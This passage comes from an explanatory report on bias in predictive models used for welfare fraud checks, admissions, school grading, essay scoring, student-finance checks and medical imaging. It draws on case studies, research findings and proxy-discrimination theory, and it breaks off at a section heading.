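- The model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. Language can reveal ethnic origin.
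- It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.
- Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. Changing only the number of children from none to one had a much smaller effect, so most of this came from other features that go with parenthood.
- It flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

These results show how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong about them, because the city withheld the labels. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that young parents with money troubles may make more mistakes on their forms, and adds that a higher recorded rate could also reflect where inspectors had looked before.

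The model was weak in any case, performing only 50% better than random selection in the city's own evaluation. If that means the people it selected had 1.5 times the random sample's 21% violation rate, about two thirds of them had done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed it had not used it. The city changed the model's features four times before suspending the model in 2021. It accepted the newsroom's overall findings and concluded that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

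### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, the city's model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and benefit recipients and tested the model for bias before using it on real applications.

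The model was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, so here too only cases chosen for investigation had labels. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities more often than other people. The developers reweighted the data, as researchers did for Viennese jobseekers, so that errors by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and errors by people with Western nationalities counted for more. On the old cases, this made the rates of wrongful flagging similar for Dutch and non-Dutch people.

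The city then ran the model on live applications for about three months in 2023, and bias reappeared, this time with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

A likely explanation is that the weights balanced errors among people the city had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Reweighting can't supply outcomes for people who were never investigated.

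The model's builders had hoped it would lead to fewer and fairer investigations than caseworkers' judgement did. The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, opposed the model because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and more accurate predictions would not have resolved that objection.

### Sweden and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency uses a model to check claims by parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on 6,129 investigations from 2017. Of these, 1,047 were random and the model chose the other 5,082. The random checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women 1.7 times as often as men.

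The evidence on origin is less clear because two reasonable tests of fairness give conflicting results, as they do for the COMPAS scores of American defendants. The model wrongly flagged people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as people with a Swedish background, but its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background. For women, both tests point to unfair treatment, although the difference in how often the flags were correct was small.

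The agency also publishes fraud estimates, which depend heavily on how it defines intent. It counts a claim with two or more wrong days as intentional, and so classifies nearly a quarter of incorrect claims as fraudulent. A threshold of four wrong days would reduce this to about 6%.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The authority chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine learning model whose features included income and whether a person was a Dutch national. According to Lighthouse Reports, it remains unclear how much of the harm came from the model. Officials also pursued families by other means, so the scandal is weak evidence about models, though it is stronger evidence of the harm a wrongful investigation can do.

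### Are caseworkers any fairer?

A biased model may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Human selection is not neutral. Rotterdam's theme investigations, for example, could profile people without software by covering all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Most of these cases can't be used to test the claim, because they compare models with random selection rather than with caseworkers. Sweden's random checks show that the model treated women worse than random selection would have, but caseworkers might have treated them even worse. Rotterdam's model was better than random selection at finding violations, but nobody has published a comparison with the city's caseworkers.

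In the American data, nearly all of the racial gap came from postal audits, where selection is largely automated. Black and non-Black taxpayers had similar rates of in-person audits, for which examiners often review the returns first. This difference may come from the label rather than the examiners, because many in-person audits begin with a ranking by total unpaid tax. In-person audits also concern different taxpayers and different mistakes, so the comparison is weak evidence in favour of human judgement.

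Amsterdam's pilot is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a model and caseworkers, and the model did worse. But it was one short trial of one model, and it does not show that the caseworkers were fair.

Models are easier to examine than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports could change one fact about thousands of people in Rotterdam and see how each score changed, which no one can do with a caseworker. But such tests help only if the city runs them and acts on the results, and Rotterdam did not use its own test. Its model had also learned caseworkers' judgements from their written comments and their past choices of whom to investigate.

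The Swedish agency argues that being selected more often is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. However, an investigator can clear an innocent parent only after the investigation has begun. Investigators also cannot correct the model when it gives a low score to someone who should be investigated, because the model does not refer people with low scores to them.

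## Teachers' grades and admissions decisions as training data

Rotterdam's welfare model learned partly from caseworkers' written opinions of the people it scored. In schools and universities, the label itself is often someone's opinion, such as a teacher's grade or an admissions decision, so a model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the judgments of teachers or admissions staff.

Random harshness and generosity cancel out over many marks, so a model trained on them can be more consistent than any one examiner. But a penalty that most examiners apply to the same group remains, and the model learns it as part of the mark, just as the hospital cost model learned the lower spending on Black patients. Bias is easier to check for in marks than in medical bills, because someone else can judge the same work without knowing who did it.

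### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save the assessors time and remove inconsistencies between them. The school rejected about three quarters of applicants at this stage, based on the written form alone, and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed.

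Franglen studied how the assessors chose applicants, wrote rules to match, and adjusted them until, by 1979, the program's decisions matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average, whatever their academic record. When some of the staff noticed these rules while reviewing the program, Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

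Two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, which may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year. The commission also criticised the staff, because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), a record of a parliamentary answer, dates the inquiry report to 25 February 1988 and confirms that the school accepted the findings. The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

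Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias and added none. That is probably right, given where the rules came from, but the program's rate of agreement with the panel does not prove it. If the two disagreed about 5–10% of 2,000 applicants, that is 100 to 200 people a year, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. A program with no deductions for sex or origin, or with harsher ones, might have matched the panel almost as well. Franglen's test measured how closely the program matched the selectors' decisions, so it could not show whether those decisions were worth copying.

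Comparing student numbers would not have revealed the bias, because 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. The proof came from the program's rules, which gave point values to preferences the selectors had never written down. Franglen had chosen those rules by hand. A modern training program fits its rules automatically and can spread the same penalty over hundreds of features, so nobody may ever find a single line that subtracts 15 points.

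### Comparing named and anonymous marks

A gap in grades between two groups does not show that teachers discriminate, because one group may have done better work. Researchers therefore compare two marks given to the same pupils for similar work, one by a grader who knew the pupil's identity and one by a grader who did not. If the gap between the groups is wider when graders knew the pupils' identities, that knowledge may explain the difference.

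Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, found such pairs in Israel's school-leaving exams. Pupils first take a school exam, which their own teacher marks. One to three weeks later they take a state exam with the same format and questions from the same bank, and two outside examiners mark it with only an ID number to go by. Lavy fitted the equation

*S* = *a* + *k*·Male + *d*·Named + *g*·(Male × Named) + *u*,

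where *S* is the score, Male is 1 for boys and Named is 1 for the teacher-marked exam. The coefficient *k* is the boys' lead on the anonymous exam, and *g* is the change in that lead when the teacher knows whose work it is. The table gives the results for four of the nine subjects, in standard deviations.

| Subject | Boys' lead, anonymous exam | Change when the teacher marks | Boys' lead, teacher-marked exam |
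|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.114 | −0.180 | −0.066 |
| Mathematics | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.191 |
| Physics | −0.015 | −0.130 | −0.145 |
| Literature | −0.475 | −0.053 | −0.528 |

Relative to girls, boys did worse on teachers' marks than on the state exams in all nine subjects, contrary to what Lavy had expected from earlier research on stereotypes. In English, boys scored slightly higher than girls on the state exams but lower on teachers' marks, so whether a model predicted higher English scores for boys or for girls would depend on which of the two it was trained on.

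*Test scores, subjective assessment and stereotyping of ethnic minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2009) compares externally marked tests with teachers' assessments for about 2.26 million pupils finishing primary school in England. Both give each pupil a numbered level. The first column of figures below covers pupils who reached level 4, the expected standard, in the English test. The second covers pupils at all levels and compares children in the same school, adjusting for test level and characteristics such as poverty.

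| Pupils | Teacher's level was below the test level | Adjusted difference from white pupils |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.4% | – |
| Black Caribbean | 17.2% | +2.5 points |
| Black African | 18.3% | +1.7 points |
| Pakistani | 20.2% | +1.0 point |
| Indian | 13.8% | −1.8 points |
| Chinese | 13.3% | −1.9 points |

Adjustment shrinks the gaps considerably and reverses the Indian and Chinese ones. But the adjusted figures are not necessarily the right ones for judging a dataset. Among pupils who reached level 4 on the test, teachers placed 19.1% of those who got free school meals below that level, compared with 11.8% of the others. If teachers underrate poor children, they underrate poor Pakistani children for their poverty too, and a model trained on teachers' assessments learns that bias along with any ethnic bias.

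Burgess and Greaves propose that teachers judge pupils partly by their experience of earlier pupils from the same group. In support, they found that teachers were less likely to underrate a pupil if that pupil's ethnic group had done well in the same school the year before. A teacher who judges this way is already making a statistical prediction from group membership, and a model trained on those judgements adds a second prediction.

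### Do classroom marks measure something else?

Teachers see pupils for a year, so their marks may reflect effort, attendance or behaviour that an anonymous exam lasting a few hours misses. If boys disrupt more lessons and teachers mark them down for it, Lavy's gap is at least partly a difference in what the two marks measure. Marks that include behaviour would still be a flawed label for knowledge of physics, but for a reason other than prejudice.

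Lavy's evidence against this explanation is decent but indirect. Under official guidelines, the school score should measure only knowledge of the subject, although schools may depart from the exam result to reflect earlier exams. There were no records of behaviour, so Lavy used each pupil's teacher-marked mathematics score from the previous year instead. Controlling for that score reduced the gap against boys only from 0.118 to 0.104 standard deviations. The size of the gap also varied with the teacher's sex, age, experience and family size, which Lavy takes as a sign that the gap comes from teachers and not pupils. The variation could also mean that some teachers care more about conduct than others.

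The state exam was not perfectly anonymous. Examiners can sometimes guess a pupil's sex from handwriting or from Hebrew's masculine and feminine verb forms. If they guessed correctly and shared the teachers' bias, the true gap is larger than the estimate. The difference is probably small, because Lavy found similar gaps in subjects where pupils mostly write numbers or tick boxes.

Burgess and Greaves compared teachers' assessments of the same pupil across subjects to test whether behaviour could explain the differences between ethnic groups. A child's general behaviour should affect the teacher's view in English, mathematics and science alike, so this comparison removes its effect. Differences between ethnic groups still remained, which is hard to explain by behaviour alone.

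An experiment can avoid the problem by giving markers identical work under different names. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, ran an exam competition in India for 69 children aged 7 to 14, with a prize worth more than half of an average family's monthly income. They photocopied the papers and attached a cover sheet to each copy with a randomly chosen name, age, sex and caste. Each of 120 teachers marked 25 copies, so about 43 teachers marked each child's paper.

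Papers whose cover sheet identified the student as lower-caste scored 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than papers with a high-caste cover sheet, a gap of at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores did not differ by sex. The caste penalty was larger for papers that a teacher marked early in the session, which suggests that teachers relied on caste while they were still unsure what counted as a good mark. Lower-caste teachers accounted for the whole effect, so recruiting markers from the disadvantaged group would not have removed it.

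Much of the variation in the marks was noise: teachers awarded partial credit differently, so they gave the same paper widely different scores. Averaging the marks of 43 teachers removes most of this noise but leaves the caste penalty unchanged, and a model trained on all 3,000 marks would do much the same.

### Newer marking studies

In a larger Indian experiment, reported in *Discrimination by Teachers*, Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani asked 1,733 teachers each to mark two short paragraphs by one fictitious pupil. The surname indicated either a general-category caste or a Scheduled Caste, one of the groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and the work was either good or poor. Good work earned about the same mark under either surname, but poor work lost an extra 0.29 standard deviations under a Scheduled Caste surname, and 0.57 if the teacher came from the general category. The penalty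 disappeared among teachers who had first watched two short animations about a surgeon facing discrimination.

This result is several times larger than Hanna and Linden's, but the newer study is not a direct replication. Hanna and Linden compared the highest caste with all the others, while the newer study focused on the most disadvantaged group. The earlier result also came mainly from lower-caste teachers, and the later one from general-category teachers.

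In Finland, the penalty affects different pupils. *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants* (Sahlström and Silliman, 2024) found that teachers graded immigrant pupils 0.06 standard deviations lower than anonymous markers did. Almost all of this gap was among high-performing immigrants, and it was largest in subjects where teachers had most discretion. A developer therefore cannot correct the grades by adding the same number of points for everyone in a group. In the Indian data, this would mostly raise marks that were already fair, and in the Finnish data it would raise weaker immigrant pupils' marks too much.

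Using anonymous exam results as the label removes the marker's bias but not necessarily the effects of earlier biased marking. A review of research from the United States and Europe in IZA World of Labor (2025) reports that biased assessments in subjects such as mathematics can affect pupils' later progress, academic track and choice of degree. A girl whose teacher underrated her at ten may know less mathematics at seventeen partly because of that assessment, and her anonymous exam result would accurately reflect the difference.

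### England's calculated grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled the exams that pupils in England take at 16 (GCSEs) and 18 (A levels). Schools sent in a predicted grade for every pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be too generous, so it applied an algorithm based on each school's past results to the rankings, as Anders, Macmillan and colleagues explain.

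Ofqual called this the direct centre-level performance approach in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. At its core was a calculation of how many pupils in a school should get each grade in a subject:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

For a given grade, *C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who achieved it. *q* is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to achieve it, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and *p* is the equivalent share for the previous pupils. *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results were on file.

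Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A and none got an A*, the top grade. This year's class of 20 has somewhat better earlier results than those pupils had, so the predicted share of As rises from 13% to 18%, while the predicted share of A*s stays the same. If all the earlier results are on file, the formula gives 10% + (18% − 13%) = 15% As and no A*s. The three pupils the teacher ranked highest get As, and even the best of them cannot get an A*, however brilliant, because no past pupil at the school got one.

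The algorithm needed enough pupils to work with, so very small classes kept their teachers' more generous grades. This helped fee-paying schools, which have more small classes. Across England, the algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades.

Ofqual looked for unfairness between groups in several ways and found little. Its *Annex Q* (2020) describes the adjustments as similar across socio-economic groups. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, and poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* examined A-level candidates with a three-grade gap between teachers' and calculated grades. Socio-economic background, special needs and home language made no difference once the analysis took schools and subjects into account, and girls and Asian pupils were very slightly more likely to have such a gap. But the algorithm used schools' past results, so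 an analysis that takes schools into account can hide some of the disadvantage of attending a poorly performing one.

The main equality analysis compared 2020 with 2018 and 2019. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) reports its conclusion that pupils had not faced systemic disadvantage because of protected characteristics or social background. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that calculated grades would have followed the established relationship between pupils' characteristics and results more closely than the final grades did. This is to be expected of a method built to reproduce past results. The comparison with 2018 and 2019 can detect a new disadvantage, but it uses any gaps in those years as the baseline, much as the agreement test at St George's used the selectors' choices as the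 standard for correct decisions.

Ofqual had a better target than St George's, though, because outside examiners had marked the earlier exams and the results contained little of a teacher's opinion of a pupil. Most of the gaps between schools were probably real differences in attainment. Many pupils objected to being graded on their predecessors' attainment, and averages by sex, ethnicity or income do not measure that.

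### When teachers' grades replaced the algorithm

Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) recounts that the public did not accept the calculated grades, and Ofqual told the exam boards to issue new ones based on teachers' judgement. Pupils received whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the algorithm's. In effect, assessment by teachers who knew whose work they were judging replaced anonymous exams in a single year, which made it possible to compare the two.

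Hester Burn, Laura Fumagalli and Birgitta Rabe compared teacher-assessed GCSE grades with exam grades from the year before. Under teacher assessment, ethnic minority pupils gained 10–20% of a grade in mathematics and lost about 7% of a grade in English relative to White British pupils, according to *How do teacher-assessed grades differ from exam grades for ethnic minority students?*, a summary from MiSoC, the University of Essex research centre where two of them work. The researchers checked whether earlier trends, a stronger year group or the limit at the top grade could explain the changes, and none fully did. A general bias for or against minorities would not easily produce gains in one subject and losses in another. The researchers think that stereotypes about particular groups and subjects played a part, but they cannot observe what teachers believed.

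Boys had previously done somewhat better than girls at A level, but their lead narrowed in 2020. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* says this may be a real change, in line with an earlier trend, or a small bias in teachers' judgements. The change favoured girls, as teachers' grading did in Lavy's data.

Even without the algorithm, schools' past results still had some influence on the grades. Schools knew that Ofqual planned to standardise their predictions, and Ofqual later found that many had used their own past results to check teachers' grades before submitting them. The government cancelled exams again in 2021. A file of English grades from 2019 to 2021 therefore contains anonymous exam results from the first year and teachers' judgements from the next two, often in the same column. A developer who pools the three years will train a model on two different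 labels.

### Predicting who will finish college

American colleges use models to predict which students will graduate. The label records a fact, whether the student earned the degree, but teachers' judgements still enter the model through features such as school grades. If teachers undermark a group, its members look less prepared than they are.

Denisa Gándara and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, trained several common types of model on a national survey that followed American high school students into adulthood. Among students who earned a bachelor's degree, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. Among students who did not earn one, the models wrongly predicted success for 65% of white and 73% of Asian students, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

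These differences could have arisen even if the grades were unbiased, because White and Asian students in the United States graduate at higher rates, and unequal base rates alone can produce such gaps. Measuring how much the grades contribute would require retraining the models with scores from anonymously marked work in place of teachers' grades and seeing how far the gaps narrow.

If a college uses predictions to choose applicants, the Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated are harmed most. If it uses them to decide who is offered tutoring, the harmful error is a false prediction of success, as with Austria's jobseekers, and it mainly affects white and Asian students.

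### Essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is the closest modern equivalent of Franglen's program. A developer collects essays that people have marked, trains a model to predict the marks, and tests it by its agreement with human markers on other essays. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that the person scored *i* and the model scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. If human markers take a point off every essay by a second-language writer and the model copies them exactly, κ is 1, its maximum.

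Disagreement between human and machine scores is no easier to interpret than agreement. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali (2012) compared these scores in two large American testing programmes and found them very similar for most groups, but the machine tended to give test takers from mainland China higher scores than people did. The machine may have given too much credit for long essays with memorised passages, or the human markers may have been too hard on unfamiliar phrasing. Agreement statistics cannot show which explanation is right, and a second set of human marks will not help if the new markers share the same habits.

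A teacher can now ask a general language model to mark an essay without first training it on local marks. This avoids copying one school's markers, but the model still carries associations from its training text. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (Kaixun Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on more than 25,000 student essays. The model could often infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language, so removing the writer's name did not make the marking fully anonymous. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as such.

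## Features that reveal a protected attribute after it is removed

Even when a developer deletes the column for race or sex from administrative or medical data, a model can often recover much of that information from addresses, job histories and diagnoses. Features that make this possible are called proxies, but researchers define the term differently and disagree about which features count.

### What makes a feature a proxy

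The broadest definition is statistical. Let *A* be the protected attribute and *R* a feature or a combination of features. *R* is a proxy for *A* if

P(*A* = *a* | *R* = *r*) ≠ P(*A* = *a*)

for some group *a* and some value *r* that occurs in the population. In other words, learning *R* changes the probability that a person belongs to the group. The same feature can be a strong proxy in one population and useless in another. Two features can also reveal together what neither reveals alone.

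By this definition, almost everything in a file is a proxy to some degree, including features that a model ignores. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by Anupam Datta and colleagues, therefore adds a second condition. It looks for "proxy use", where some part of the model both predicts the protected attribute strongly and influences the decision. To measure influence, a program replaces that part's value with the value from a randomly chosen person, leaves everything else unchanged, and counts how often the decision changes. A human then judges which of these uses are wrong. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls the two conditions proxy capacity and proxy use, following Michael Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022).

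Niki Kilbertus and colleagues gave a causal account in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). On this account the attribute must affect the proxy, and the proxy must affect the decision. If *D* is the decision, the test in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) amounts to

P(*D* | do(*R* = *r*)) = P(*D* | do(*R* = *r*′)) for all *r* and *r*′.

Here do(*R* = *r*) means setting the feature to *r* for everyone, rather than selecting the people who already have that value. If the equation holds, there is no proxy discrimination through *R*. The test needs a correct causal diagram, and *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) notes that someone has to label each proxy in the diagram by hand.

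The three accounts treat familiar features differently:

| Feature and attribute | Association | Association and influence | Causal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, for ethnicity | A proxy in a segregated city, hardly one in a mixed city | Counts only if changing it would change some decisions | Counts if ethnicity affects where people can live and postcode affects the decision |
| Gap in employment, for sex | A proxy where mothers take most of the leave | Counts only if the model uses the gap, or something calculated from it | Runs from sex through childcare, but someone must decide whether the gap is also a fair reason |
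| Breast cancer diagnosis, for sex | A very strong proxy among patients who have it | Counts in a model of cancer care that relies on it | Runs through biology, and most people would accept the diagnosis as a medical reason |

An average measure of association can mislead when a feature reveals the protected attribute for only a small part of the population. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have had breast cancer, and 990 of them are women. Someone with a breast cancer diagnosis is 99% likely to be a woman, but the absence of a diagnosis reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, because about half of the other 99,000 people are women too.

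The employment gap is harder to judge. An employer might argue that skills fade during three years away from work, a jobseeker might reply that the gap mainly separates mothers from everyone else, and both could be right. The causal account makes the disagreement explicit but can't settle it.

Association can also arise without any causal path. If a benefits file covers only people who are over 60 or born abroad, age will be a good proxy for origin in that file. A model can use this association as easily as a causal one. Association is therefore the right starting point for checking a dataset, because there is no decision to test yet and often no agreed diagram of causes. A feature's influence on decisions matters once there is a model, and causation matters when someone has to defend using the feature.

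### The argument for deleting the attribute

Organisations often defend a model by pointing out that it does not use race, sex or nationality. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Discriminating against a group means treating its members differently because they belong to it.
2. A model can treat people differently only through the features it receives.
3. The developer has deleted the protected attribute from those features.
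4. The model therefore cannot treat people differently because of their group.
5. Its decisions therefore do not discriminate.

The second premise is true. The third is true of the column itself, but the remaining features may still reveal the same information. The fourth step therefore fails when those features include good proxies.

An invented example shows how much bias can remain after the protected attribute is removed. Teachers give equally good pupils from groups A and B average marks of 60 and 50. The pupils live in two equally sized neighbourhoods, one 90% A and the other 90% B. A model that predicts marks from neighbourhood alone gives 59 in the first and 51 in the second. The average prediction is then 58.2 for group A and 51.8 for group B, so 6.4 of the original 10 points remain. The model also penalises the few group A pupils who live in the second neighbourhood.

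Removing a protected attribute does not make predictions equal across groups, even when the labels are unbiased. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* points out that if the outcome is associated with the attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association.

Under European law, a rule can discriminate even if it doesn't refer to a protected attribute. The law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a European court ruling on a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the court found indirect discrimination.

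Removing a protected attribute ensures that two people whose remaining features are identical get the same score, which rules out an explicit deduction like the one for women in the Austrian jobseeker model. But this does little for groups whose members rarely have the same remaining features as everyone else.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim the higher grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students by their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, and sent inspectors to some of their homes. The scoring system was a set of rules, not a trained model. DUO developed the rules with municipalities and fraud investigators and adjusted them after checks in pilot regions.

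According to the foundation Algorithm Audit, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. Members of parliament then asked the education minister whether it was naive to think that ethnicity played no role because it was not in the algorithm. The minister repeated DUO's statement that the algorithm contained neither ethnicity nor nationality, and said that only an investigation could show whether they influenced the outcome indirectly (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2023).

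The scoring formula was

risk score = *E* × (*D* + *C*).

*E* depended on the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels to 0.8 for university. *D* came from a table of ages and distances, and *C* was a correction for certain differences in recorded ages. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. Two 20-year-olds who live 7 kilometres from their parents, with no correction, would both start with 65 points. A student at the lowest vocational levels would score 78 and be high-risk, while a university student would score 52 and not be.

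DUO had no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to test each feature. A student has a non-European background here if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Grant recipients in 2014 | Share with a non-European background | How the rules treated them |
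|---|---|---|
| All | 22.0% | – |
| Lowest vocational levels | 63.3% | Higher risk |
| University | 13.2% | Lower risk |
| 50 km or more from parents | 11.1% | Lower risk |
| Aged 25–50 | 43.2% | Mostly lower risk than younger students |

The rules also gave high scores to students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but not at the same postcode, and these students were unusually likely to have a non-European background. Students with a non-European background also tended to be older, and the rules mostly gave lower scores to older students, but this did not cancel the effect of the other two features. Overall, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be placed in the high-risk categories.

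Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be picked for a check. The formula explains only part of this disparity. Staff went through the ranked lists by hand, and among students the formula had rated high-risk, they picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity in the manual selection arose. One possible source is the working instructions, which excluded student houses from visits.

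The 2019 results show how a summary ratio can hide a proxy. That year, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to be rated high-risk. But the formula gave a score of zero to anyone whose distance was unknown, which was common among refugees and other migrants whose parents had no known address. The children of non-European migrants, whose distance was usually known, were still over-represented in the high-risk categories.

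In 2014, 86.3% of the students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant had a non-European background. The published figures imply that home visits found misuse by about 60% of the selected students in this group and about one in six of the others. Students with a non-European background may have broken the rules more often, but these figures cannot establish that, because the visits covered only students who had come through a biased selection and Algorithm Audit could not test the visits themselves for bias. The random sample was too small to settle the question. However, students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

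Type of education was especially hard to defend as a criterion because it revealed a lot about origin but little about misuse. In a later answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said DUO's own research had found the statistical link between education and misuse too weak to justify the criterion.

The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the risk factors, DataGuidance reports. It also put the number of students selected and checked between 2013 and 2022 at about 21,500. According to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, the authority said the agency missed the problem because people associate discrimination with facts such as origin or religion and overlook unjustified distinctions based on other data.

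DUO switched to purely random checks in June 2023. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. That October, a court in Overijssel ruled that the evidence against one student was unlawful because of indirect discrimination, according to a government letter, Hoger Onderwijs en Studiefinanciering's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in 2026 a national commission against discrimination recommended random samples, or checking everyone, across government. DUO is nevertheless working on a new selection system, which outsiders will review before it is used.

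### Race in medical images

An auditor could test each of the three inputs to DUO's formula, but an X-ray has no columns to test or delete. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *Reading Race* (2021) that models could predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, in several kinds of scan and many datasets. Clinical experts can't easily do this, and no known visual sign explained how the models could.

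In the version published in 2022, models predicted patients' race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. The factors that might most obviously explain this predicted race much less accurately, with AUCs of only 0.55 for body mass index alone and 0.61 for the patients' diseases.

How hospitals take and process chest X-rays partly explains why models can predict race from them. William Lotter (2024) showed that technical settings influence these predictions, partly because the settings differ between racial groups in the original datasets. Adjusting for such differences also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in some groups. A proxy for race can therefore lie in how a machine is used as well as in the patient's body, although these settings do not account for everything the models can detect.

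The researchers behind the 2021 result trained models specifically to predict race, so it shows that the data can serve as a proxy for race, but not that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race. Ben Glocker and colleagues (2023) argued that recovering race from a diagnostic model's internal features does not prove that the model's diagnoses depend on it. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) did find that such models use demographic shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts reduced unfairness on data similar to the training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals.

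### When a model should have fewer features

When the label is itself a proxy, a developer can be wrong to keep a proxy feature just because it helps to predict that label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel proved when this is the case.

Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y*′ the proxy label. *X* stands for the features that stay in the model and *Z* for the one in question. The long model predicts *L* = E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*] and the short model predicts *S* = E[*Y*′ | *X*]. The theorem gives the difference between their squared errors on the true outcome:

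E[(*L* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = *G* − 2E[Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*)].

*G* is the amount by which *Z* reduces the squared error on the proxy label, so it is never negative. In this equation *G* counts against the long model, which is better only if the last term outweighs *G*. A developer who tests the model on recorded outcomes counts *G* as a benefit instead.

The rule is simplest when *Z* enters the long model as a straight line, *L* = *f*(*X*) + *cZ*. Write *V* for the average variance of *Z* among people with the same *X*, and *K* for its average covariance with the true outcome among them. The difference becomes

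*c*²*V* − 2*cK*.

The coefficient *c* has the same sign as the feature's conditional correlation with the proxy label. If *K* has the opposite sign or is zero, including the feature increases the error, so the developer should drop it. By the same algebra, a feature also increases the error when *K*/*V*, its proper coefficient for the true outcome, has the same sign as *c* but is less than half as large.

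### The policing example

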